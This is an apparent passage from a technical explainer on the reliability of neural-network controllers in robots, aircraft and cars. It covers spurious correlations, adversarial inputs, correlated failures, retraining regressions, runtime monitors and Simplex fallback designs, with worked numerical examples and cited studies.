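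Those tests change the scene before the robot starts. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) changes it partway through, and reports that this caused between 20.8 and 56.1 per cent of otherwise successful runs to fail across fourteen controllers. The controller with the smallest overall fall in success, 11 percentage points, lost the largest share of its successful runs. Its overall fall was small because it had succeeded in only 26.1 per cent of runs to begin with.

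Some changes in conditions are invisible to a robot's sensors. In one *CUPID* experiment, a robot arm was trained to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and the rest picked it up first, and the robot learned to always slide it. When the researchers changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, sliding became unreliable and every attempt failed. Removing the demonstrations that the method identified as the cause raised the success rate to between 84 and 88 per cent. This worked because the demonstrations already included a strategy that suited the altered bin.

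### Accidental correlations

The dashboard brake light was an effect of braking, but a misleading clue may also accompany the right answer by coincidence. The National Academies mention a system that distinguished bears from dogs largely by the snow in the background. Its answers could be correct as long as the bears were pictured in snow.

Chakraborty and Bansal found a similar fault in a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network estimated the aircraft's position and heading from a wing-mounted camera, and a proportional controller used the estimates to steer. From certain starting positions, the network treated a marking at the side of the runway as the centreline, and the aircraft steered off the runway. When the researchers covered the marking in the image with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied correctly. It also did so from the same place at night, when the marking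 was too dark to cause the error, although darkness caused failures elsewhere.

Random testing took an average of 145 simulations to produce this fault once. Chakraborty and Bansal instead calculated which starting states led off the runway, using the network's output at each point on a grid. This took about 6.5 hours, compared with an estimated 67.5 days to simulate a full run from every point. The method requires a lot of computation for plants with more state variables, and people still had to examine the images to work out the cause.

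Robot models can also score well while making little use of their instructions. When Fei and colleagues removed the written instruction, one model performed almost as well as before on a set of tasks with different objects. When they instead asked for another object in the same scene, success fell nearly to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task. The models had apparently linked each scene to a movement.

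*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) notes that extra recordings reduce such shortcuts only if they add the relevant variation. In another *CUPID* experiment, a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically otherwise. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both movements, but horizontal pulls appeared more often against a white background. In tests against a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, and it succeeded 44 per cent of the time. Removing half the demonstrations, chosen to weaken the link between the background and the movement, raised the success rate to 84 per cent.

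### Small changes chosen to mislead

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered slightly to change a network's output. Such inputs work because an image contains so many numbers that small changes to them can add up to a large effect. The taxiing network's images had 360 × 200 pixels with three colour values each, or 216,000 numbers. Suppose a network estimated the distance from the centreline in metres as a weighted sum of these numbers, each between 0 and 1, with weights of 0.001 or −0.001. Raising every number with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering every other number by 0.01 would shift the estimate by 2.16 metres. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 5 millimetres.

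Real networks are more complicated, but for small enough changes they often behave roughly like such a sum. Testing with ordinary sensor noise would therefore make the network look much safer than it is. Deliberately chosen changes of 0.05 would produce an error of 10.8 metres, which is more than the 10 metres between the simulated runway's centreline and its edge.

Attackers can sometimes mislead a learned controller without access to the camera's data. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab put small stickers on a road surface and got a Tesla's driver-assistance system to steer towards the oncoming lane. Defences have improved, but the National Academies report that the best networks on a well-established benchmark classify little more than 70 per cent of images correctly under attack. Formal proofs of robustness, where feasible, cover only restricted kinds of change, such as those that keep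 the total alteration to the pixels within a limit. A sticker can alter a few pixels a great deal, so a proof about tiny changes may not cover it.

### Wrong commands without an alarm

A computer can usually detect a disconnected sensor or a corrupted memory chip, but a network's errors are harder to detect because the hardware is normally working and the command may be well within its permitted range. The network's confidence is not a reliable warning either. Suppose a network calculates the probability of a clear road as 1/(1 + e^(−4x)), where x is a feature of the image that lay between −1 and 1 in training. At x = 1 the probability is 98 per cent. For an unfamiliar image with x = 5 it is 99.9999998 per cent, although the training data included no such images.

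In a second simulation by Chakraborty and Bansal, a wheeled robot navigating a building crashed after its network predicted, with high confidence, a target inside a wall. Changing the wall's colour corrected the prediction.

*CalVLA* (2026) describes the same problem in robot arms, which can keep issuing confident commands after missing a grasp. The paper attributes this to imitation learning, which teaches a network what action an expert took but not whether its own attempt will succeed. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) compared such models' confidence with their success rate and found errors that they could reduce by combining the results of several prompts or rescaling the confidence for each part of the action. These corrections improve the confidence estimate but do not make it dependable in conditions unlike the calibration data. Engineers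 can add a separate novelty detector to flag unfamiliar inputs, but it may also miss some.

### Copies that fail together

Butler and Finelli's objection to duplicated programs applies even more strongly to duplicated networks. Two units that each fail once in 1,000 cases fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent. Two copies of one network with fixed weights give the same command for the same input, so they fail together once in 1,000 cases. The second copy protects against a failed computer but not against errors in the network.

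Training two different networks helps less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest, because some inputs are difficult for both. Suppose one case in 500 is difficult, for instance because of fog. Each network fails in half of those cases and never otherwise, so each fails once in 1,000 cases. Multiplying these rates gives one joint failure in 1,000,000. Even if the networks fail independently within the difficult cases, both fail in a quarter of them, or once in 2,000 cases overall, which is 500 times as often.

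Adding a third network and taking a majority vote does not help either. In half of the difficult cases, at least two of the three networks fail, so the system fails once in 1,000, as often as a single network. If the networks failed fully independently, the system would fail only about three times in a million.

Fei and colleagues' results suggest that different networks share weaknesses. The average success rates of all ten models fell by between 45 and 88 percentage points when the arm started from a different pose. These averages do not show whether the models failed in the same runs, and several of the models are closely related. Still, an engineer who used two of them together would have little reason to estimate how often both would fail by multiplying their failure rates. Redundancy is more promising if the second unit works differently, such as a radar that measures distance and a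 simple rule that brakes when the distance is too short.

A fault in a learned controller can affect a whole fleet. If a network confuses a certain runway marking with the centreline, every aircraft that uses the network and approaches the marking from the same position, in the same light, will make the same mistake. Human pilots would make mistakes too, but probably not all at the same marking. When someone discovers a shared fault, every vehicle may need a correction.

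### Losing old behaviour after retraining

Retraining can correct one fault and introduce others, even if average performance improves. Researchers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the old version handles 900 of 1,000 test cases correctly and the new one handles 930. The new version may have corrected 70 errors and introduced 40, so 4.4 per cent of the cases that used to work now fail. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that negative flips in image classifiers are most likely when an update adds new categories. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies the same effect in language models.

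Learned robot controllers can lose entire skills when they are trained on a new one. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*, Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026) started with a simulated robot that succeeded at ten tasks 90.8 per cent of the time. They then trained it to stack blocks, which it did with 93 per cent success. Its success on the original ten tasks fell to 16.6 per cent, and to zero on six of them. An engineer who tested only block stacking would have missed this loss.

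Mixing old material into the new training prevents much of this loss. Garg and colleagues had the old controller attempt its original tasks and added ten of these attempts per task to the training data. Success on the old tasks then fell only to 70.6 per cent. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports better results when engineers keep some of the original data. Two large models learned a series of ten tasks, and without old data their success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 70 and 75 percentage points. When training included about a fifth of each earlier task's data, the average loss was close to zero, though gains on some tasks may have offset losses on others.

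Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation*, point out that retraining shifts every trajectory a little and produces no list of what changed, so engineers have to repeat every later test. They instead leave the original network unchanged and add separate recovery skills, each with a rule for when it takes over. No rule may activate at any state in the stored successful runs. When those runs are repeated in a repeatable simulation, the original controller therefore issues the same commands as before, and the plant passes through the same states.

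In tests on simulated humanoid robots, two updates for each of four combinations of robot and movement added 62 recoveries across 192 pushes not used in training, without losing any of the base controller's successes. Dropping the restriction gained another 33 recoveries, but eight protected runs no longer finished. But the guarantee covers only the stored runs, and real sensors and motors never repeat a run exactly.

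### The Boeing 737 MAX

Conventional software can fail in many of these ways too. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the wing appeared to meet the air at too steep an angle. Each aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. Indonesian investigators found that a replacement sensor on the first aircraft read about 21 degrees too high. In response, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down as the pilots pulled it back up.

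MCAS used no neural network, and its software broadly did what its designers had specified. It issued dangerous commands in response to a plausible reading from one sensor, and every aircraft of the type carried the same design. Boeing had analysed the hazards but assumed that pilots would recognise and counter the problem within seconds. Written requirements therefore do not guarantee safety, and a learned controller that compared both sensors might have been safer than MCAS.

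Investigators could trace the Boeing 737 MAX crashes to specific design decisions, and Boeing could state the corrections to the flight-control software, MCAS, precisely. The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once for each event, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. Engineers can check each of these rules directly. If a neural network had learned the same bad behaviour from examples, retraining it with faulty sensor readings might have helped, but nobody could have read the new rule in its weights. Engineers could still have put the sensor comparison outside the network. Although the MCAS fault was traceable, US regulators kept the aircraft grounded for about 20 months.

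### Differences of kind and of degree

Most of the differences are of degree. A conventional controller can also meet conditions its designers did not expect. The rule u = −0.6x fails if the example plant's growth factor rises above 1.6, but an engineer can calculate that limit in advance. Identical conventional programs also fail together. In 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket lost both inertial reference units within a tenth of a second of each other because they ran the same software and hit the same error. Patches to ordinary software often break something that used to work, and attackers exploit ordinary programs with crafted inputs.

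The main difference in kind is that engineers cannot read a trained network's rule and compare it with what the designers intended. Corrections are also harder to confine, because the same weights affect the response to many different inputs. Both differences are smaller for some systems. A verifier can check a small network over its whole operating range, and Li and colleagues' method confines an update even though the original network remains unreadable.

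Learned systems could nevertheless cause less harm overall. Total harm depends on how often accidents happen and how severe they are, not on whether their causes are familiar. In tasks such as driving, the realistic alternative is usually a person, because nobody has written adequate rules for interpreting the scene. At the death rate RAND used, the roughly 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive each year would produce about 35,000 deaths. If automated cars prevented 14,000 of these and caused 5,000 of a new kind, there would be 9,000 fewer deaths a year. A correction can also reach every car in a fleet, whereas what one driver learns from a mistake does little to improve other people's driving.

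Developers can estimate a learned controller's benefit in common situations long before they can measure the harm it causes in rare ones. A faulty update could also affect thousands of cars at once. The argument for a learned controller is weaker where a reliable conventional one already exists. If the conventional controller causes one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, replacing it can prevent very little harm, and even a very rare new error could outweigh the benefit.

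## Detecting failure while the system runs

Neither training nor testing removes every rare error from a learned controller, so engineers also try to catch errors as they happen. A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the controller is still reliable. Most monitors compute a single score from their input and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. A fallback controller or a person then takes over. Monitors differ mainly in what they measure, and therefore in which failures they miss.

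### Limits on the plant's state

The simplest monitor compares measurements of the plant with fixed limits. In the example plant, x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + u(k) with commands between −0.05 and 0.05, no controller can recover from a deviation beyond 0.5. The alarm has to sound before then because the fallback controller needs time to take over. If that takes three steps, and the network might send +0.05 at each, a deviation x could grow to 1.331x + 0.1655, so the alarm has to sound at about 0.25 to keep the deviation below 0.5.

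*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) presents a more elaborate monitor for a simulated taxiing aircraft. A network guided the aircraft by camera, as in Chakraborty and Bansal's tests. Some of the monitor's rules were simple limits, such as requiring the aircraft to roll forwards at less than 5 metres per second.

Other rules took time into account, because the feedback loop corrects brief errors. A heading error above 10 degrees raised an alarm only if it lasted more than 10 seconds. The monitor could also check for too many brief errors within 20 seconds, check for oscillation, and check that the aircraft neared the end of the runway within four to five minutes.

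To choose the limits, He and colleagues simulated runs from many starting positions. Almost every run strayed more than 30 feet from the centreline, about half stayed within 40 feet, and all stayed within 50. A tight limit would therefore stop nearly every run, while a loose one might let the aircraft leave the runway.

They used the same kind of analysis for dirt on the camera lens. Dirt was harmless in many parts of the image but high-risk near the horizon and close to the front wheel. The monitor therefore located the dirt, weighted it by the risk at that location, and raised an alarm only if the problem persisted. Shutting down the network for every spot of dirt would have caused many false alarms. He and colleagues presented this as an initial case study and did not report how often the monitor caught failures.

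The weakness of state limits is that the monitor can react to an error only after the error has moved the plant in a way that some sensor measures.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A novelty detector checks the network's input instead, so it can raise an alarm before the plant has moved. The basic method describes each input by a set of features, measures their distance from the features of the training data, and raises an alarm if that distance is too large.

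*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses a more refined score in a method called FAIL-Detect. The method trains a second network to turn observations from successful runs into random noise with a known distribution. Familiar observations should then come out as typical noise, but unfamiliar ones tend to produce numbers that are too large, so the score is the sum of the numbers' squares. In one task, each observation had 274 numbers. For ideal noise, the sum would average 274 with a standard deviation of about 23, so a score of 400 would be very unlikely.

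No novelty detector of this kind can detect every kind of novelty. The National Academies call deep networks "lazy" because they learn to represent only what their training task requires. If a new input differs from the training data only in ways the network's features don't capture, its features look normal. Suppose a network computes 1,000 features, each a weighted sum of the 216,000 numbers in a taxiing image. At least 215,000 independent changes to the image would then leave every feature the same. Real networks are not linear, but they also discard most of their input. Xu and colleagues noticed that their learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images.

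More varied training data reduce the problem, but engineers cannot measure how much of it remains. If they could collect every kind of novel example, they would train on them, and the examples would no longer be novel. They can withhold some kinds of object from training and test whether the detector notices them. But according to the National Academies, nobody can check before deployment whether those objects are representative of what the system will encounter.

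Novelty detectors also raise alarms about harmless changes. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes a method that passes anomalies to a vision-language model, which discards those that do not threaten the task. This should reduce false alarms, but the model may also discard a real failure.

### Disagreement between networks

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same job from different starting weights or on different samples of the data. The monitor gives all of them the same input and measures the spread of their commands. If five networks command steering angles between 1.9 and 2.1 degrees, the input probably resembles the training data. If the angles range from −10 to 12 degrees, the training data did not determine the right command for that input, and the monitor raises an alarm.

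The networks can still agree on a wrong answer. If all five were trained on the recordings with the dashboard brake light, they may all brake only when the light is on.

Running several networks also takes a lot of computation. Some controllers choose commands partly at random, so a monitor can instead sample several commands from one network, but this takes time too. *SAFE* (2025) reports that drawing ten samples instead of one made two robot controllers about 1.5 and 2.2 times slower.

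### Conformal prediction

A score needs a threshold. Conformal prediction is a method of choosing one that limits the rate of false alarms, whatever the score and however it is distributed. The engineer records n successful runs and notes the highest score in each. Let q be the k-th smallest of these, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Then, for a new successful run:

P(highest score ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

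With 99 runs and α = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest score, and a new successful run has at most a 5 per cent chance of causing a false alarm.

The proof assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order. The new run's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and it exceeds q only if it takes one of the last five. The assumption fails if someone has knocked the camera or the robot has started a different task since calibration, which is when a monitor matters most.

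The guarantee also does not limit how many failures the monitor misses. A monitor that assigned random scores would satisfy it while catching only about 5 per cent of failures.

Small samples weaken the guarantee further. The lowest limit on false alarms that n runs can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), with the threshold set at the highest recorded score, so a 5 per cent limit takes at least 19 runs. In some real-robot tests, Xu and colleagues had only 12 successful runs to set the margin above the average score, so the best limit they could guarantee was 1 in 13, or 7.7 per cent.

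Their threshold also varied during a task, because a score that is normal while the robot is reaching for an object may be abnormal after the robot has grasped it. They used some successful runs to find the average score at each moment, and others to decide how far above that average to set the threshold.

### Consistency and progress over time

Many robot controllers that use action chunking execute only part of each block before planning the next. Successive plans overlap, so a monitor can compare them. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, calculate:

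c = (1/M) [|a_1 − b_1| + … + |a_M − b_M|]

Here a_1 to a_M are commands from the previous plan that the robot had not yet executed, and b_1 to b_M are the new plan's commands for the same moments. If the previous plan moved the robot 1 centimetre left at each step and the new plan moves it 1 centimetre right, c is 2 centimetres. A large value suggests that the controller is no longer producing a coherent sequence of actions.

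How quickly STAC, an earlier consistency monitor, detects failure depends heavily on its threshold. Xu and colleagues tested it on a simulated task that took about 151 steps when it succeeded. STAC detected failures after an average of 352 steps with its fixed threshold and 119 steps with one that varied over time.

A robot can also fail while its successive plans agree. Ma and colleagues found that the π0 controller did this by often repeating the same unsuccessful grasp. Another controller often stopped moving, and a third swung its arm about. They therefore combined c with the size of the commands, but for π0 these signals alone did worse than chance on unfamiliar tasks. The detector needed people to mark when the failures began.

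A progress check covers some of these cases by testing whether the task is advancing. The taxiing monitor's time limit for reaching the end of the runway is a simple example. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel that pairs a consistency check with a vision-language model that judges progress. It notes that raising an alarm when either check detects a problem can increase false alarms. If each check alone gives false alarms in 5 per cent of successful runs, the pair may do so in up to 10 per cent. A progress check is also slow because it must allow a normal run enough time to advance.

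### How well monitors work on robots

Xu and colleagues tested their method on four simulated tasks, including fitting a square nut over a peg, and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and wiped up a spill. They reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs with no false alarm. Guessing would give 50 per cent. With the best-performing score in each case, balanced accuracy averaged about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on the real robot. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best score after the test. On average, the fastest monitors raised the alarm before a successful run would have finished.

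The results were worse when the real robot was given a crumpled towel or one of an unfamiliar colour. With thresholds set under the original conditions, some monitors flagged most runs, including nearly all the successful ones. New thresholds helped, but setting them required successful runs in the new conditions. Xu and colleagues suggest that some false alarms were reasonable, because many successful runs were slow or jerky.

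*SAFE* trains a small network on both successful and failed runs to estimate from the controller's internal features whether a run will fail. This adds less than a millisecond per decision. The researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks with a real robot arm, and kept three tasks out of training. The network gave a failed run a higher failure score than a successful one 86.8 per cent of the time on the training tasks but only 64.2 per cent on the other three, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

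The false-alarm rate exceeded the one set by conformal prediction on three of five benchmarks, because the calibration tasks differed from the test tasks. With one simulated controller, the monitor flagged 40 per cent of failures immediately after the first step. An alarm that early more likely reflects a difficult task or starting position than a mistake in progress.

Ma and colleagues attribute badly timed alarms to the training labels. Labelling every moment of a failed run as a failure trains the monitor to treat the normal behaviour at the start as failure. In a small share of the training runs, they marked by hand when each failure began. On unfamiliar simulated tasks with the controller π0, their monitor ranked a failing moment above a normal one 90.5 per cent of the time, compared with 76.6 per cent for the better version of SAFE. With another controller, OpenVLA, their monitor did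 no better than SAFE.

*ActProbe* (2026) reports that a monitor using only the commands can raise alarms before a failure becomes visible. Ma and colleagues' comparison casts doubt on this competing method, which scored 55.4 per cent in their test with π0 on unfamiliar tasks.

A monitor that raised an alarm at the start of every run would catch every failure with the longest possible warning, but it would also raise a false alarm on every successful run. *ReAP* (2026) therefore uses a combined measure that rewards early detection and penalises both missed failures and false alarms.

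*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports figures that are easier to interpret. On a real-robot task with a stove, the best monitor that the researchers had fixed in advance caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in eight successes. With so few successes, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from under 1 to about 53 per cent. The median alarm came two seconds before the operator stopped the robot. On a task with cups, the best monitor caught 8 of 14 failures. It missed all four attempts that failed on the first cup, because they ended before the robot reached any state that the monitor had learned.

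### Why most alarms may be false

In the stove test, eight of the nine alarms were correct, but 11 of the 19 attempts failed. A controller in service should fail far less often. If it failed once in 1,000 attempts and the monitor kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, only about 0.6 per cent of the alarms would be correct.

The same problem affects much better monitors. Suppose one time window in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 99 per cent of dangers with false alarms in 1 per cent of safe windows. In a million windows:

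- 100 are dangerous, and the monitor catches 99 of them.
- 999,900 are safe, and the monitor raises false alarms in 9,999 of them.

Only 99 of 10,098 alarms, about 1 per cent, are correct. If each window lasts a second, a false alarm occurs about every 100 seconds. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

Requiring an alarm in two consecutive windows might achieve this. If the errors were independent, false alarms would fall to 1 per cent of 1 per cent, and about half the remaining alarms would be correct. But the glare that causes one false alarm is usually still there a second later, so the real improvement would be smaller. Waiting for the second window also shortens the warning by a second.

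### What a false alarm costs

A monitor may still be worth having even if 99 per cent of its alarms are false. Suppose each correct alarm prevents $1 million of damage and each false one causes a stop that costs $100. Over the million windows, the monitor prevents $99 million of damage, and its false alarms cost about $1 million. The monitor would do more harm than good if each false alarm cost more than about $9,900, which is possible if an unnecessary stop can itself cause a crash. Operators who hear a false alarm every 100 seconds are also likely to start ignoring the alarms.

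If the monitor produced a reliable probability of danger, the engineer could calculate the threshold directly. With C as the cost of a false alarm and B as the benefit of a correct one, the alarm should sound when the probability exceeds:

C / (C + B)

With C at $100 and B at $1 million, this is about one in 10,000. The probability of a rare danger is hard to estimate reliably, so engineers often choose an acceptable false-alarm rate instead. Xu and colleagues accepted false alarms in 5 per cent of successful runs. That rate would allow 25 false alarms a day for a robot that completes 500 runs a day.

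A milder response allows a lower threshold, because each false alarm is less disruptive. The National Academies give the example of a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. It can slow down and try again as it gets closer, which is much less disruptive than an emergency stop.

### Monitors that fail with the controller

A monitor helps most if it detects the failures the controller cannot avoid, but the two may fail for the same reason. Suppose a monitor uses the taxiing network's position estimate to check that the aircraft is near the centreline. If the network mistakes another marking for the centreline, the estimated error can stay close to zero while the aircraft leaves the runway. A monitor that uses the network's internal features has a similar weakness, because it cannot detect anything the features omit.

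As with duplicated networks, multiplying the failure rates of a controller and its monitor gives too low a figure when the same conditions can make both fail. If a controller fails in one case in 1,000 and its monitor misses one failure in 100, the product is one undetected failure in 100,000 cases. But if a tenth of the controller's failures come from glare that also blinds the monitor, and the monitor misses one in 100 of the rest, the rate is about one in 9,200.

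A separate sensor reduces this risk. The monitor designed by He and colleagues can use redundant sensors and pilot input. Zheng and colleagues want each learned component to report "unknown" when its inputs are missing or too uncertain, so that the monitor does not treat a guess as a fact. This works only if the component can detect its own uncertainty.

The same problem affects checks on the operating domain. A car designed for clear weather may rely on a learned vision system to detect fog, and the National Academies point out that errors in that system become errors in the check.

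### Watching the outcome instead

A monitor can avoid the limits of novelty detection by checking the aircraft's position instead. If satellite positioning shows that the aircraft is moving away from the centreline, something is wrong, whether the cause is an unfamiliar image, a worn tyre or a fault that nobody has thought of. The position measurement also does not depend on the camera.

But the alarm may come too late. An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second with a steady heading error of just over 10 degrees drifts sideways at about 0.87 metres per second. If the alarm sounds only after ten seconds, as in He and colleagues' heading rule, the aircraft is already about 8.7 metres from the centreline. The edge of Chakraborty and Bansal's simulated runway was 10 metres away. Braking at 2 metres per second squared would stop the aircraft with about 20 centimetres to spare. With a heading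 error of 12 degrees, it would leave the runway before the alarm. With a two-second delay, the alarm would sound when the aircraft was about 2 metres from the centreline, but brief errors would cause more false alarms.

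## Fallback controllers and safety filters

An alarm prevents harm only if something can still return the plant to safe operation when the alarm sounds. In most designs, a fallback controller does this, and it is simpler than the network and easier to analyse. The monitor has to act before the plant reaches a state from which the fallback controller can't recover.

### The Simplex design

The standard arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and others proposed in the 1990s so that engineers could try out new control software on a running plant. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, treat it as one form of run time assurance, in which a trusted component overrides a controller that nobody has fully verified. With a neural network as the unverified controller, each time step goes as follows:

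1. The network reads the state and proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller computes its own command from the same state.
3. The monitor predicts the state that the network's command would produce.
4. If the fallback controller could still keep the plant safe from that state, the network's command goes to the plant. If not, the fallback controller's command goes instead.
5. After a switch, the fallback controller stays in charge until the plant meets a separate condition for handing control back.

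Suppose the plant starts in a state from which the fallback controller can keep it safe. If the network's command would take the plant out of such states, the monitor rejects it and uses the fallback controller's command, which keeps the plant within them. The plant therefore stays safe however bad the network is, and engineers can retrain or replace the network without repeating this proof. But the proof assumes that the measurements and the prediction are right, and that the engineers know from which states the fallback controller can keep the plant safe.

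Hobbs and colleagues distinguish fallback controllers that only end an emergency and then return control to the network from those that finish the task themselves, usually less well than the network would.

### Inside the limits and already lost

The switching rule depends on three sets of states defined in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026). The safe set contains every state within the plant's limits. The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback controller can return the plant to its target without leaving the safe set. The monitor keeps the network in control while the plant's state is in the trigger set and switches to the fallback controller when the state leaves that set. The trigger set must lie within the recoverable set, which lies within the safe set.

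The example plant, x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + u(k), has safe limits of −1 and 1 and accepts commands between −0.05 and 0.05. The fallback controller can hold the state only up to 0.5, the point of no return in the earlier example. From 0.6, even the strongest correction lets the state grow to 0.61, then 0.621, and it passes 1 on the seventeenth step. Every reading in the first sixteen steps is within the limits, although no controller can prevent the violation.

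Al-Eryani calls it a common error to treat the safe and recoverable sets as the same. The two sets do coincide if the fallback controller is strong enough. With commands of up to 0.1, the controller could hold the example plant anywhere up to the limit of 1.

The trigger set has to be smaller still if the network can act before the fallback controller takes over. The earlier alarm at 0.25 allowed for three worst-case commands. The switch has to come by about 0.33 to allow for two, and by about 0.41 to allow for only one.

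A monitor that checks each command before it reaches the plant can wait longer before switching to the fallback controller, but recovery then takes longer. Under the badly fitted rule u = −0.05x, the deviation grows by 5 per cent a step, and such a monitor would not reject a command until the deviation had reached 0.496. The fallback controller would then need 48 steps to bring the deviation below 0.1, compared with 19 steps after a switch at 0.41.

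Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, describe a rover whose fallback controller brakes as hard as it can. The rover's stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its maximum deceleration. With a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, a rover 20 metres from a wall can stop in time from 10 metres per second, which takes 10 metres, but not from 15 metres per second, which takes 22.5 metres. A monitor that measured only the distance to the wall could not detect whether the rover was still able to stop, because that distance is the same in both cases.

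For most real machines, nobody knows the recoverable set exactly. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) estimated it for a system in which a small network balanced a pendulum upright on a motor-driven arm. The monitor used the angles of the pendulum and arm, and their rates of change, to calculate a number that was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of an ellipsoid. The researchers expected this ellipsoid to lie well inside the true recoverable set. When the number reached 1, the monitor switched to a conventional fallback controller.

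Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee would require the monitor to predict the next state, because one bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable set before the monitor reacted. They left this prediction out to save computing time, relying on the ellipsoid being a cautious estimate, and saw no resulting failures in their experiments. They also checked the edge of the ellipsoid in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5 per cent, and found no unrecoverable states, though they note that such sampling cannot provide an absolute guarantee.

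The pendulum's monitor also switched to the fallback controller if the network's command was late. The network ran under Linux, which does not guarantee response times. The monitor and fallback controller ran separately on the same chip, under a real-time operating system. In 10,000 samples, the slowest round trip to the network took 3.98 milliseconds, just under the control period of 4 milliseconds.

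### Handing control back

In the traditional Simplex design, according to Phan and colleagues, the fallback controller keeps control permanently after taking over. This is safe but loses the network's performance after a single error. Hobbs and colleagues describe two alternatives. An unlatched design returns control to the network as soon as the plant is back in the trigger set. A latched design waits for a separate release condition, which may be a quieter state, a fixed time or a person's decision.

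Unlatched designs can switch rapidly between the network and the fallback controller. If the example plant's monitor switches at 0.25 and a faulty network always commands +0.05, one command from the network pushes the deviation above 0.25. The fallback controller then takes three or four steps to bring it back, so the cycle repeats every four or five steps. If the monitor waits until the deviation is below 0.1 before returning control to the network, a cycle takes nine or ten steps. Nesti and colleagues used the same remedy for the pendulum, switching to the fallback controller at 1 and returning to the network only below 0.1.

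Frequent switching wears out actuators, and the abrupt changes can be unpleasant for passengers. Frequent switching can also make a plant unstable, as in the earlier example of two alternating rules.

The network may still be faulty after the plant has settled, so Phan and colleagues propose simulating the two together for a number of steps and handing back control only if no new switch would occur. A five-step simulation would be enough to reject the network stuck at +0.05, because its fifth command takes the plant past 0.3 even from a deviation of zero. A poor hand-back rule would reduce performance, but Phan and colleagues point out that it would not affect safety, because the monitor still checks every command afterwards.

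### Retraining the network after a switch

A network that regains control unchanged may repeat its mistake, so Phan and colleagues' design, Neural Simplex, retrains the network while the fallback controller controls the plant. At each step the network still proposes a command, and a program simulates the command's effect on the plant for one step. The command receives a large penalty if it would take the plant out of the recoverable set, and a performance score otherwise. Reinforcement learning then uses these results to adjust the network's weights. The program could instead train the network on the fallback controller's commands, but the network would then learn to imitate a controller designed mainly for caution.

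Phan and colleagues tested the value of the penalty on a simulated pendulum. They used two reinforcement-learning algorithms and trained each network for a million time steps in one of two ways. In the first, the fallback controller replaced each unrecoverable command, and the network learned from the replacement. In the second, the network received a penalty for proposing an unrecoverable command, and the run ended safely. They then ran each trained network from 1,000 random starting states. The networks that learned from replacements issued an unrecoverable command in every run, after about 15 steps on average. The networks that received penalties issued none in runs of 500 steps.

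A fallback controller that silently corrects errors during training can therefore leave the network dependent on it. This result comes from one simple plant, and 1,000 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3 per cent. Retraining in service can also make a network lose old skills as it gains new ones, as described earlier. In this design the monitor should prevent this loss from becoming dangerous, but the network may need the fallback controller more often in situations it used to handle.

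### Checking a plan instead of a controller

Simplex normally requires engineers to prove in advance where the fallback controller works, which is hard for plants with strongly nonlinear dynamics. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that proof with a check during operation. The design keeps a stored plan that is already known to be safe, and each step works as follows:

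1. The network proposes a command.
2. A planner, which may itself be an unverified network, proposes a sequence that starts with this command and ends in a condition that can continue safely for ever.
3. The monitor simulates the whole sequence, or calculates every state it could lead to if the plant's behaviour is uncertain.
4. If the sequence is safe, it replaces the stored plan. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the old plan stays.
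5. The plant receives the first command of the stored plan, and the rest remains in store.

As long as the first stored plan is safe and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one, the plant always has a safe plan to follow, even if both the network and the planner are faulty. Even a monitor that rejected every new plan would provide this guarantee, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the network keeps control throughout if its commands are always recoverable and the planner and monitor always find and accept a safe plan when one exists.

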